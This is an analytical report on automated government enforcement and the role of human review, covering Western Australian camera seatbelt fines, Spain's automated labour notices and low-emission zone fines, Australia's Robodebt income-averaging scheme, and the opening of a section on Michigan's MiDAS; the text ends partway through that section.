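The government says drivers must ensure that their passengers are properly restrained. By September 2026, however, police had dropped hundreds of seatbelt cases because they had difficulty proving that drivers knew their passengers were not properly restrained, according to WhichCar. Police commissioner Col Blanch said prosecutors withdrew the fines and demerit points when a driver offered a reasonable defence and there was "no reasonable prospect" of a conviction. He added that drivers could not simply make up a story.

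Julie Freeman, the opposition's road safety spokesperson, asked in parliament for an exact number. In a party media release, *AI Camera Fines Dropped* (Freeman, 2026), she wrote that the minister had declined to answer because of "the complexity of the question". She also asked what the government would tell drivers who had paid identical fines. The release is partisan, but her question is serious, because drivers' chances of avoiding the fine and the points depended partly on whether they were willing to go to court.

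Hugo Burton raised such a defence in a Queensland court in January 2026, ABC News reported. His passenger had moved the seatbelt under one arm during the trip, and Burton, who represented himself, argued that constantly checking the belt would have been impractical and possibly unsafe. The magistrate, Kerry Magee, agreed that it was not reasonable to expect him to keep looking across at the passenger. Her decision does not bind courts in Western Australia, but drivers there make much the same argument.

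A fine for a passenger's belt is a false positive, even if the photograph is accurate, when the driver has done everything the law can reasonably expect. If the law makes the driver liable regardless, the fine is correct and withdrawing it is mercy. Adjudicators cannot settle this by looking more closely at the image. When only the passenger's belt is wrong, the state could start by sending the driver a caution or asking for an explanation, although some drivers would then escape a deserved fine by inventing an excuse.

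In Canberra, a legal error that no photograph could show cast doubt on about 13,000 seatbelt fines. The authorities had certified the cameras to detect phone use but had not updated a legal document to include seatbelts. Josh Rynehart, the head of Access Canberra, the agency responsible, maintained that the evidence was correct and that the only question was whether a court could admit it. The courts had upheld all 20 of the seatbelt offences that drivers had contested. About 6,500 drivers had already paid, and Access Canberra considered their cases settled.

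### The new freeway cameras

Western Australia began using fixed cameras at two more sites, both on Perth's Mitchell Freeway, on 1 June 2026. Speeding brought a fine from the first day, but for six months drivers caught with a phone or an incorrectly worn seatbelt received a caution. Fines and demerit points for those offences were due to begin on 1 December. The government says the fixed cameras work in the same way as the trailers, so the new fines come from the same kind of photograph.

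6PR's *‘Robodebt on wheels’* (2026), published by the Perth radio station the day before the change, refers to four fixed cameras that were about to start issuing fines. The official page lists four fixed sites in total, but the two on the Kwinana Freeway were already issuing fines. The station's guest, Taylor, speaking for the Seatbelt Advocacy Group, put the total number of seatbelt fines at roughly 85,000 and complained that the cameras were picking up passengers doing ordinary things, such as handing a dummy to a baby in the back seat. Cedar News' *AI traffic cameras fine 300,000 WA drivers in first year* (2026) gives a total for all offences and reports the government's view that the cameras are making roads safer.

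A caution period gives regular freeway drivers a chance to learn about the cameras before they have to pay. It does not remove the delay between an offence and its notice, so a driver could still incur several fines before the first notice arrives.

### New York's bus cameras

Human review also failed to prevent mistaken tickets in New York, where the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) has cameras on some buses to catch vehicles that block bus lanes. In 2024 the program mistakenly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles, according to Route Fifty's *Human review, responsibility should be the ‘core feature’ of AI solutions*. More than 870 of them were legally parked. The MTA said its staff had been reviewing the cases.

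These were errors in a stricter sense than many of the Western Australian withdrawals, because a legally parked driver has committed no breach and no question of leniency arises. Route Fifty does not identify the technical cause or describe what the reviewers saw, so it is unclear whether they overlooked the evidence or never had it. A sharp picture of a parked car may still leave out the sign that permits parking there. A reviewer who relied on the software for the parking rules would then approve the ticket, and so would a second reviewer with the same picture. The Alameda-Contra Costa Transit District in California similarly issued US$110 tickets to some cars that were legally parked away from a bus stop, and it also said that staff had reviewed the cases.

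Parking officers in Las Vegas have more evidence to review. The city's software compiles images of the vehicle, the number plate and nearby signs, along with location data. Maria Tamayo-Soto, the city's parking services manager, told Route Fifty that officers might also have to visit the scene and take more pictures, because the software cannot fully interpret things like temporary signs. An officer can then issue the ticket, change it to a warning or dismiss it. Tamayo-Soto said the city had received no complaints about the technology, but this is an official's assessment of her own program, not a measured error rate. Officers can visit a car that is still parked, but the adjudicators in Perth cannot go back to a car that passed a camera at 100 km/h.

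## Spain: automatic notices from the labour inspectorate and in low-emission zones

A Spanish decree of 2021 lets the labour inspectorate skip the human check that Australian reviewers make before a fine is sent. Software may compare official records, find a breach and notify the employer, and an inspector examines the case only if the employer objects. The inspectorate had apparently still not begun using this power in early 2026. Cities around Barcelona, however, were already fining drivers based on number plates read by software, including some drivers whose cars were being carried by tow trucks at the time.

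### How an automatic notice works

The legal basis for the labour inspectorate's automatic notices is *Real Decreto 688/2021, de 3 de agosto* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2021), in force since 1 January 2022. It added a chapter on automated action to the existing rules on labour and social security penalties. The chapter covers only the central government's inspectorate, not the regional authorities that also impose such penalties.

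If a bar owner registers a new waiter with social security three days late, a program can find the delay in the social security files without anyone visiting the bar. Before the inspectorate can act on the delay automatically, its director must publish a resolution listing the kinds of breach that the software may handle. The resolution must also name the bodies that specify, maintain and supervise the system, and the body responsible for it if somebody challenges a notice. The director then issues an order for each batch of similar cases, setting the criteria that the software applies to each employer.

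The software compares the inspectorate's data with the records of other public bodies and generates a notice for each breach it finds. The notice must include the facts, how the inspectorate established them, and a statement to the employer that the process was automated. It has an electronic seal instead of an inspector's signature. The employer has 15 working days to respond.

| The employer's response | What happens next | Does an inspector examine the case? |
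|---|---|---|
| She pays | The penalty falls by 40% and the case ends | No |
| She does nothing | The software can generate a proposed decision, which goes to the authority that imposes the penalty | No |
| She objects, for example because the facts are different | An inspector or sub-inspector reports on the objection, and the case continues under the ordinary procedure | Yes |

If she does nothing, another authority still makes the final decision. For many social security breaches, this is the provincial office of the social security treasury. But an official there would work from a notice and a proposal produced by the same software, so the official's approval could amount to what the European Data Protection Supervisor calls quasi-automation.

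An objection must go to an inspector if the employer raises new facts, argues that the notice describes the facts inadequately, or claims that she could not defend herself properly. For example, if the bar owner explains that the waiter really started three days later and that her accountant entered the wrong date, she is raising a new fact, and an inspector has to consider it. It is less clear whether an inspector must review an objection from an employer who accepts the facts but thinks the software applied the wrong rule. According to the decree's preamble, an inspector steps in whenever an objection needs a legal assessment, but the article that sets out the grounds does not mention purely legal objections.

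Having an inspector check the notice in advance would not have helped the bar owner much. The inspector would have seen the same dates in her file that the software used, including the accountant's mistake, and would have had to contact the bar to learn more.

### How far the inspectorate has gone

In February 2021, six months before the decree, the law firm Cuatrecasas wrote in *Sanctioned by a robot* that the inspectorate was already running campaigns that used automated proceedings against late registration. This seems to contradict later accounts. A law passed in January 2021 had recognised automated notices in principle, but the detailed procedure did not yet exist. The campaigns may have used software to find late registrations and left inspectors to issue the notices, but the firm's description is too brief to tell.

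Two years later the inspectorate was still testing the system and planned to use it at first only against employers who failed to register workers, according to the European Labour Authority's *New regulatory and automated scheme of sanctions to tackle undeclared work* (2023). By February 2024 the software was also finding employers who misused hiring incentives. Inspectors still reviewed every notice before it went out, although the Authority reported that the system was ready for full automation. It listed remaining difficulties, including public acceptance, human supervision and technical problems with the inspectorate's case-management software.

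The most recent evidence is from Parra Gutiérrez (2026), a serving labour inspector, who writes in *La permanente difícil misión de la Inspección de Trabajo y Seguridad Social* that the legal basis is in place and that launching automated checks and penalties will allow efficient control, mainly of formal obligations. The future tense suggests that they had not been launched when he wrote, in about February 2026. Díaz Rodríguez (2026), in *El mundo digital y la Inspección de Trabajo*, describes automated penalties as making headway, which could refer to the law or to practice. Inspection of late registration was most likely still partially automated in early 2026, but this inference rests on the wording of one article.

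Better evidence should eventually be public, because the director must publish the list of eligible breaches before the software can issue notices on its own. The inspectorate created its own official website for electronic procedures in April 2025, under the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 30 de abril de 2025* (2025). Another decree requires such websites to carry an up-to-date list of automated actions. But Spain had no central register of automated actions in October 2024, when Cerrillo-i-Martínez completed *Spain* (2026), a survey of the country's law on automated administration.

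The European Labour Authority's two accounts also omit the number of notices the software has generated and the share that inspectors rejected. The rejection rate would be especially useful for deciding whether to drop the advance check. If inspectors had examined the notices carefully and rejected almost none over several years, the check would be preventing few wrong penalties. With a rejection rate of one in ten, full automation would send employers the tenth of notices that inspectors now stop.

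The inspectorate's other plans keep inspectors involved. Its strategic plan for 2025 to 2027, in the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 8 de septiembre de 2025* (2025), calls for large-scale matching of tax and social security data to find part-time workers who really work longer hours, interns doing ordinary jobs, and employees whom companies pass off as self-employed. A match gives the inspectorate a reason to investigate but cannot establish the breach, because whether someone is truly self-employed depends on how the person works. The plan also commits the inspectorate to "at least" one artificial intelligence project to improve how it manages its work, though Díaz Rodríguez detects some discomfort with the technology in the plan's approach.

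Another project, the Ariadna application, lets the inspectorate and regional authorities process penalty cases in a shared electronic system, according to the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2026). Processing a case electronically is different from deciding it automatically, because an official can still read the whole file on screen.

Fully automating notices for simple breaches would give inspectors more time for workplaces where someone has to interview the staff. The time saved would be only what they now spend checking notices, because partial automation already drafts them. Inspectors' workload is growing, with complaints and tip-offs to the inspectorate up by 43% between 2021 and 2024. The European Labour Authority also expects routine detection to make employers more careful about deadlines.

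### Cars fined on tow trucks

Barcelona and several neighbouring municipalities introduced rules in December 2019 to keep the most polluting vehicles out of a low-emission zone. *Las obligaciones sujetas a control administrativo automatizado* (Capdeferro Villagrasa, 2023) examines the system. Cameras at the entrances photograph passing vehicles, and software reads each number plate and looks up the vehicle's environmental label. If the vehicle is not allowed in, the software identifies the offence and the fine so that the city can notify the owner without a police officer checking each image.

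The city fined the owners of several cars that tow trucks were carrying to a workshop for repair or scrapping. The rules banned driving such cars in the zone, but these were being towed. The truck was clearly visible in the photographs included with the notices. Capdeferro takes the cases from press reports and does not give a total, so they don't establish how common the error was.

In the tow-truck cases, a person who glanced at the photographs would probably have rejected the fines. Unlike in the bar owner's case and many of the Western Australian ones, the authority already had the evidence of the mistake, and validation would have caught it before the vehicle's owner received anything.

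Validation would also have taken fairly little staff time. Sant Cugat del Vallès, a town near Barcelona with the same kind of zone, produced 4,406 notices between November 2021 and April 2022. At thirty seconds each, checking them all would have taken about 37 hours over six months. Barcelona's system initially generated more than 900 notices a day, which would have taken about seven and a half hours to check, or roughly one person's working day.

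The high court of Catalonia annulled Barcelona's ordinance in March 2022, but Capdeferro's argument about the tow trucks still applies wherever a city treats a plate inside the zone as proof that someone drove the car there. The camera worked, and the software read the plate correctly. If the same software had reviewed the owner's objection, it would have found the plate on the same list and confirmed the fine. Capdeferro concludes that the law must guarantee review by public employees. A program that recognised tow trucks could have prevented these fines, but only after someone had noticed the problem.

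### Writing rules for machines

Capdeferro Villagrasa also thinks that when lawmakers write a rule, they should decide whether a machine can enforce it. He draws on Denmark, where a political agreement in 2018 called for legislation that computers could apply. A rule of this kind uses precise terms and has as few exceptions as possible. It leaves no room for judgement about whether a breach occurred or how large the penalty should be, so that software can check compliance by comparing data.

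The low-emission zones come close to this. Sant Cugat bans listed vehicles between 7:00 and 20:00 and sets a single fine for each class of offence (€100, €200 or, during a declared pollution episode, €500), so software does not have to choose an amount within a range. The labour inspectorate's penalties fit less well, because the law sets ranges and lists circumstances that can make a breach more serious. Capdeferro notes a partial solution in the same law, which has the inspectorate propose the lowest amount if none of those circumstances is relevant. Software could therefore propose the minimum for the bar owner's three-day delay, but a person would have to consider whether a case deserved more.

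Although the zone had a precise list of vehicles and fixed fines, the software issued the tow-truck fines to people who had done nothing wrong. A camera can have difficulty recognising "driving", even though the term seems clear. Clear rules reduce disagreements about what the law means, but they cannot ensure that the data describe what happened. A drawback of fixed penalties is that a driver who enters the zone once by mistake pays the same as one who ignores the ban, unless the law allows for repeat offences.

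Because of these limits, Capdeferro wants the law to treat a fully automated decision as provisional and possibly wrong. Spanish law gives weight to what an inspector records because of the inspector's training and professional standing, and Capdeferro argues that a computer's output should not carry the same presumption. He also wants recipients to be told that a notice was automated, since they are then more likely to suspect a misunderstanding that a person would have noticed. He recommends regular checks of the system, which could reveal errors that nobody has contested.

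Capdeferro's other main concern is the number of fines that can build up before a driver hears about the first. Barcelona fell behind in processing its 900 notices a day, and some drivers had broken the rule repeatedly before any letter arrived. The city apparently tried to send each of them only one notice. Western Australia withdrew some repeat fines, but only after drivers had asked for a review. Capdeferro would write protection against such a build-up into the law. One version would bar a second fine for the same kind of offence until the driver had paid the first or the authority had made it final. An authority could also count all identical offences before the first notice as one, or cap the total fines over a month or a year.

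Cuatrecasas expected the same problem with labour notices. Each late registration is a separate breach, so a company with a faulty payroll process could face a large number of penalties at once. "The robot will not think," the firm warned. The general rules require the inspectorate to put breaches in the same field into one notice if it finds them in the same inspection, but the penalties in that notice still add up. A rule that counted them as one breach would help a company that had made an honest mistake, but it would also help one that had ignored the deadline for sixty workers. A cap on the total would still allow a higher penalty for sixty late registrations than for one.

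In the region of Valencia, software called SALER looks for signs of wrongdoing in the administration's own files while officials are still working on them. It sends alerts to inspectors and does not propose penalties. Alerts suit suspicions such as a conflict of interest, because a match between two names may be a coincidence. The inspectors must analyse each alert before deciding what to do with it.

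### Which decisions should people make?

Spain's general law on public administration, Law 40/2015, defines an automated action as one that an authority carries out entirely by electronic means, within an administrative procedure, without a public employee directly intervening. The authority must decide in advance who will supervise the system and who will answer legal challenges. Cerrillo-i-Martínez finds no general requirement in Spanish legislation for a person to supervise automated decisions, and the legislation adds nothing to the EU's rules on data protection. Spain's non-binding Charter of Digital Rights would leave discretionary decisions to people unless the rules allow automation with suitable guarantees.

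A power is discretionary when the law lets an official choose between several lawful outcomes. Juli Ponce, a Spanish legal scholar, argues for a "humanity reservation", under which only people may make certain decisions. He recommends prohibiting the use of artificial intelligence in exercising discretionary powers. Alejandro Huergo Lora considers it valid for an authority exercising such a power to use algorithmic predictions among other factors.

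The two positions would lead to different results even where an official signs every decision. Suppose an inspector has to set a penalty within a range, and software predicts how likely the employer is to break the law again. Huergo Lora would let her consider the prediction, while a ban of the kind Ponce proposes would prevent her from seeing it. The ban makes more sense if officials are prone to automation bias, but it deprives them of useful information if they weigh the prediction properly. Legal argument alone cannot settle the dispute, because it depends partly on how officials behave, which experiments can test.

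Supporters of reserving decisions for humans can also argue that discretion exists because lawmakers could not foresee every case, so a program that applies criteria written in advance removes the flexibility the law meant to provide. But software would at least treat identical employers alike. Cerrillo-i-Martínez thinks no single answer fits every discretionary power if a machine can match or improve on the quality of human decisions. This condition is hard to check because people may disagree about which of two lawful outcomes was better.

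In Aragon, a region in north-eastern Spain, Law 5/2021 prohibits automated action where the authority must apply subjective criteria. Galicia's 2019 law, by contrast, directs the regional government to encourage automation. Aragon's limit applies to its own public sector, so it does not bind the national labour inspectorate, but late registration is a useful test of it. The delay can be established from dates, so it looks like an ideal case for software.

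But under the principle of culpability, an authority may punish people only if they were to blame for the breach. Díaz Rodríguez observes that automated penalties have revived old debates about this principle. If the bar owner tried to register her waiter on time but the government's website was down, the registration was still late, and deciding whether she should have tried again that evening requires judgement. The decree deals with this by assuming that the facts are generally undisputed and sending disputed cases to an inspector, which works only if employers with a good excuse come forward.

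### Does the discount discourage valid objections?

The 40% reduction gives recipients of a notice a reason not to object. To get it, the bar owner must pay within the 15 working days she has to object. Payment counts as an admission of responsibility, and she gives up all further objections and appeals within the administration. The waiver does not mention the courts, but a judge might be sceptical of someone who had already admitted the breach. She must therefore choose between the discount and a human review before anyone has looked at her case.

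Suppose someone faces a €1,000 penalty, which a 40% discount reduces to €600 if she pays now. Objecting would cost her €200 in fees and lost time, and she would still owe the full €1,000 if she lost. On average, objecting is cheaper than paying now only if her chance of winning is above 60%. Without the discount, the threshold would be 20%. The discount raises it by 40 percentage points, whatever the size of the penalty.

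If 100 employers in her position each had an even chance of winning, all of them could expect to be better off financially by accepting the discount, even though about 50 would have won. On a penalty of €300, even an employer certain to win would save €20 by paying. Small firms, which are less likely to have a lawyer on staff, would probably find it harder to object than large firms would. Parra Gutiérrez cites official figures showing that over 90% of Spain's 3.3 million companies had no more than five employees at the start of 2025.

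This calculation describes only incentives, and employers may behave differently. Some will object on principle, and others will pay without working out their chances. To measure the effect, the inspectorate could offer different discounts to randomly chosen groups and have inspectors check a sample of the paid notices in each. If a larger discount led to more wrong notices among the paid ones, that would show it discouraged valid objections. Comparing the years before and after the decree would be less reliable, because a general law already provided for reductions before 2021.

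The government's case for the discount is mainly about saving work. In the decree's preamble, published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado, it argues that early payment removes many procedural steps for both sides and makes penalties easier to collect. Spain's labour ministry, the Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social, also considered clear rules on the reduction important for the rights of people who are penalised. An employer who knows she registered a worker late benefits because she pays less and can stop thinking about the case. Inspectors can then give more time to contested files. If nearly all the notices are correct, most people who take the discount will benefit in the same way.

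The argument is stronger when an inspector has checked the notice first, as was still the practice in February 2024. Under full automation, when an employer pays, the case closes without an inspector having seen it. A wrong notice is then taken to be correct, just as a wrong fine is in Western Australia if no one contests it.

If the law let employers who object in good faith keep the discount when they lose, they would be less deterred from objecting, and the inspectorate could still keep most of the savings. In the €1,000 example, objecting would be worthwhile for the bar owner with a 33% chance of winning instead of 60%. More employers with weak cases would also object, and inspectors would have to read their objections. The present rules strengthen the deterrent when several parties are liable for the same breach. If one objects, the others lose the discount, so they may press a company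 with a good defence to pay.

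## Robodebt: Australian welfare debts raised without a caseworker's check

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that used software to compare tax records with the earnings people had reported while on welfare benefits. Anyone who could not explain a difference could end up owing money to the state. As with Spain's automatic notices to employers, failing to answer counted against the recipient, but Robodebt relied on an estimate of people's earnings rather than on dates in official records. The government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested only on the estimate.

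The record only partly supports the common view that Robodebt proves a caseworker should check every automated decision, because staff had already used the same estimate by hand in a programme covering 100,000 cases.

### How staff used to check earnings

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings to Centrelink, the payments service then run by the Department of Human Services, while employers report each worker's annual pay to the tax office. The department had compared the two sets of figures since 2004. *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated complaints about federal agencies, describes the procedure that the automated system replaced. The comparison produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated about 20,000 with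 the highest risk.

A compliance officer first asked the recipient for payslips. If the payslips did not arrive or were not enough, the officer used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer, then entered the actual earnings for each fortnight into a debt calculator. Guidelines let the officer spread a yearly income figure evenly across the period only after trying "every possible means" of finding the actual earnings.

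Under Robodebt, Human Services could raise a debt on the basis of an unexplained discrepancy alone. It expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, roughly 39 times the previous number, and to go back as far as the 2010–11 financial year. It could do this because it would no longer ask employers for records, and recipients would enter their own information online. The government expected the budget package that contained the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

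### How averaging created a debt

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits. She correctly reports that she earned nothing while on benefits. Her employer reports A$26,000 to the tax office and gives the whole financial year as the period of employment. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and attributes A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no work.

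The size of the debt depends on the benefit rules. In a simplified version of those rules, she receives A$600 a fortnight, can earn A$200 without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar she earns.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
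| Benefit she received | None | A$600 |
| Benefit due on her actual earnings | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$200 |
| Alleged overpayment | None | A$400 |

Over 13 fortnights the alleged overpayment comes to A$5,200, although she received exactly what she was entitled to. Human Services could also add a 10% "recovery fee", which would bring the total to A$5,720.

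The error would disappear if she had earned the same amount all year or her employer had given the dates she worked. But employers did not have to give a period more precise than the financial year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the later public inquiry, argued in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that people without standard full-time hours were unlikely to have steady earnings. Students were especially exposed to the error because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

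Averaging could also favour the recipient, as Glenn noted. If a man on benefits hid A$2,000 that he earned in one fortnight, and the software averaged it over that fortnight and the next, when he earned nothing, only A$1,000 would count against him in the first. So averaging could understate what people owed as well as leave them with debts they did not owe.

### Recipients had to disprove the estimate

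Human Services first wrote to the recipient, asking her to confirm or correct the tax office's information online. The woman in the example might well confirm the A$26,000, because she did earn that much that year. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found that people who confirmed the figure received no warning that the department would then average it. According to the inquiry's overview, which the law blog barnoldlaw (2023) reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, the software also averaged the income of people who never replied.

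To avoid the debt, she would have had to enter her earnings for each fortnight and support them with evidence, sometimes from five years earlier. The department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some letters went to old addresses. The department had also left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

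Officials had reason to expect that few people would correct the figures. In a 2015 pilot, only 40% of recipients contacted the department after its first letter, and half of those went ahead with the tax office's data. If the full scheme followed the same pattern, about 80% of cases would rest on that data. According to the department's figures, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system by 27 January 2017, had debts based on averaging.

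Critics at the time quoted an error rate of about 20%, the share of cases in which Human Services raised no debt after contact with the recipient. Glenn rightly objected that this figure did not measure wrong debts, but it also did not show that the remaining debts were correct. A person who never opened the letter and received a false debt would have counted among the other 80%.

### Why the scheme continued for four years

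In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might conflict with the law. The legislation required officials to use a person's actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, Human Services told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The version that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and falsely said that officials would not change how they assessed income.

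The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It also found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it lacked the admissible evidence to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt.

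Human Services paused the online system in January 2017 after an outcry over false debts. Three months later the Ombudsman concluded that the system complied with the law, and it resumed. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser on such questions, advised that aspects of income averaging did not comply with the law. In November the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone, and late that year the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In 2020 the government decided to reduce to zero every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging. Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to Cabinet as a minister, apologised as prime minister in June 2020, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024).

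### The debts and the settlements

*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment approving the latest settlement, gives the fullest official account of the scheme's scale. The government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

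These totals count unlawful debts, but some of the people included had been overpaid. When Human Services recalculated their debts from other evidence, they owed at least as much as they had repaid. The share of the 433,000 people who owed nothing would better measure how often averaging gave a false result, but it cannot be calculated from the court's totals.

In June 2021, Justice Murphy approved a first settlement of A$112 million and called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration", as Jenkins (2021) reported in *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds*. The government also agreed not to pursue the invalid debts of certain members of the class action, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

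The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen in 2021. These supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office. To prove misfeasance, claimants must show that an official knew an act was unlawful and would probably cause harm, or was recklessly indifferent to those risks. The parties settled before a court decided whether individual officials had committed misfeasance.

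On 23 June 2026, Beach set aside the orders approving the first settlement and approved a new one of up to A$548.5 million, on top of the A$112 million already paid. Compensation accounts for A$475 million, including A$35 million that goes to the company that helped fund the litigation. People who paid more than they owed can take A$1,750 without proving a loss. Those who paid nothing, or who owed at least what they had paid, can take A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Claimants with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment instead. Beach expected the fixed payments to be complete by February 2027 and the individually assessed ones by the end of July 2028.

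### Would a caseworker have stopped the debts?

The Royal Commission considered the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Distinguishing a misapplied rule from a faulty one helps test this claim. If a driver holding a wallet is fined for holding a phone, the rule is sound, and a person who looks carefully can see that it does not apply. A faulty rule gives wrong results even when everyone follows it.

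The averaging rule itself was wrong. An official checking the woman's file could confirm that A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000 and that she had reported no earnings while on benefits. If instructed to apply averaging whenever a recipient had not supplied other evidence, the official would approve the A$5,200 debt, and so would a second official with the same instructions.

From July 2015, before the online system existed, Human Services staff manually applied the same approach to 100,000 discrepancies. If the recipient did not respond, staff relied on the tax data to raise a debt. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* includes this manual programme in the official definition of Robodebt. Staff helped people who replied, since each of them spoke to a compliance officer who could listen to an explanation and help enter the right figures. Having an employee handle the file gave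 people who did not reply little protection from averaging.

The 2026 settlement also distinguishes averaging from automation. It pays nothing to people who received a Robodebt letter and then supplied income information from which Human Services calculated a debt. They too had dealt with the new system, but Beach considered their exclusion fair because the department had not raised an unlawful averaged debt against them. Their exclusion does not prove that every such debt was correct, because a settlement is a compromise.

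An official with more freedom could have prevented many of the false debts. Under the old procedure, the woman's payslips or her employer's payroll records would have shown that she stopped work halfway through the year. Glenn describes the real case of Ms C, who studied and worked casually for several employers in 2013. The online system gave her a debt of A$4,386.09. She had trouble getting payslips because one employer had closed and another had archived its records, but she eventually supplied some evidence. A manual reassessment in January 2017 reduced the debt by 88%, to A$507.55. Her case shows what an official could achieve by using actual earnings, but it came from a complaint, so it does not indicate the average reduction.

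Employees slow the spread of a bad rule even when they only apply it. After the full launch in September 2016, Human Services sent 20,000 letters a week, about the number of cases its staff had once reviewed in a year. Within five weeks, it had contacted as many people as the whole manual programme had covered. The Commission's view of automation is therefore persuasive on how the harm grew so large, but not on why the debts were unlawful.

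### Warnings from people who saw the fault

Some employees recognised the problem. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* says that Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, began writing to her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016 about debts based on averaged income. The Canberra Times reported that she retired in mid-2017 after nobody heeded her warnings that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people. Taylor had the knowledge that supporters of human review hope staff will have, but she had no authority to change the rule.

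Officials had also objected before the scheme began. One of them, Kimber, wrote in a draft email that neither policy nor legislation supported the proposal, but editing softened the wording. Wilson emailed her own concerns about averaging two years before she misled the Ombudsman about it.

InDaily's *Robodebt public servants 'lost their way' and broke rules* (2024) reports that a later inquiry into public servants' conduct found that employees felt unable to raise risks under an intimidating senior leadership. SBS reported that the inquiry found 12 breaches of the public service code by Campbell and 13 by Leon, both former department heads. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* suggests that automation bias also helps explain why so many people recognised the flaws but did not challenge the system's output. That may be true of some managers, but not of Taylor, who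 distrusted the output and said so.

Recipients could appeal a debt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could overturn it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous first-level decisions. These rulings helped the few recipients who reached the tribunal, but Human Services did not treat them as evidence against the rule and went on averaging everyone else's income.

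After suicides that families or others linked to the scheme, officials may have reviewed the individual files, but neither department carried out a substantive review of the scheme itself, according to Royal Commission findings reported in Osborne's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*.

The Ombudsman examined the whole system, but without an honest account of the legal advice. Glenn's eight recommendations mostly concerned clearer letters, better telephone help and support for vulnerable people. He also wanted Human Services to obtain records for people who had genuinely tried and failed to get them, which would have prevented some false debts. But he left averaging in place as the default. In April 2019, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on the recommendations. Seven months later, the government abandoned averaging as the sole basis for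 debts.

### What the Royal Commission wanted to change

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, none of which called for a person to approve every automated decision. It asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation, under which people would have a clear way to seek review and could read a plain explanation of how the process worked. Agencies would also make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and a new or existing body would have the power to audit automated systems.

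Other recommendations deal with the ignored warnings. Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, should consult frontline staff about new programmes, and managers should respond to their feedback. The agency should tell senior officials about tribunal cases that raise important legal questions. The tribunal's successor should publish significant first-level decisions on social security, so that lawyers and recipients can see when the same rule is repeatedly rejected.

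UTS (2023) reported that the government accepted the recommendations for a legal framework for automated decisions and an audit body in November 2023. The National Anti-Corruption Commission said in 2026 that agencies had implemented the changes to budget proposals and to dealings with the Ombudsman. Those changes should make it harder to hide legal advice from Cabinet or an investigator. The Commission's statement does not cover the legal framework, the reform that most directly concerns systems like Robodebt.

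Terry Carney, a specialist in social security law, is cautious about the reforms as a whole. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he argues that they protect individual rights better than before and are promising but untested against systemic harm. He thinks they do little about the deeper structural causes.

Restoring the old procedure for every discrepancy would have been expensive. If each of the 783,000 reviews planned for 2016–17 had taken two hours, Human Services would have needed about 950 full-time employees. It could have reviewed fewer cases instead. The Royal Commission thought the 20,000 highest-risk files that staff had already been examining each year had probably yielded most of the money recipients owed. An independent expert with access to the business rules could also have found the flaw in income averaging before any letters were sent, by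 testing it on one hypothetical worker who was paid in only 13 of the year's 26 fortnights.

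## Michigan: fraud findings with and without staff involvement

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a computer system that could find benefit recipients guilty of fraud and penalize them without an employee deciding the case. Robodebt mostly involved demands for repayment of benefits, but a fraud finding in Michigan could multiply the bill by five.

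The agency later re-examined more than 62,000 of these findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of those the computer had resolved and 44% of those it had referred to an investigator. The difference is some evidence that staff prevented wrong findings, but the two groups of cases also differed in other ways. Western Australia has not published a similar check of its uncontested fines.

### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

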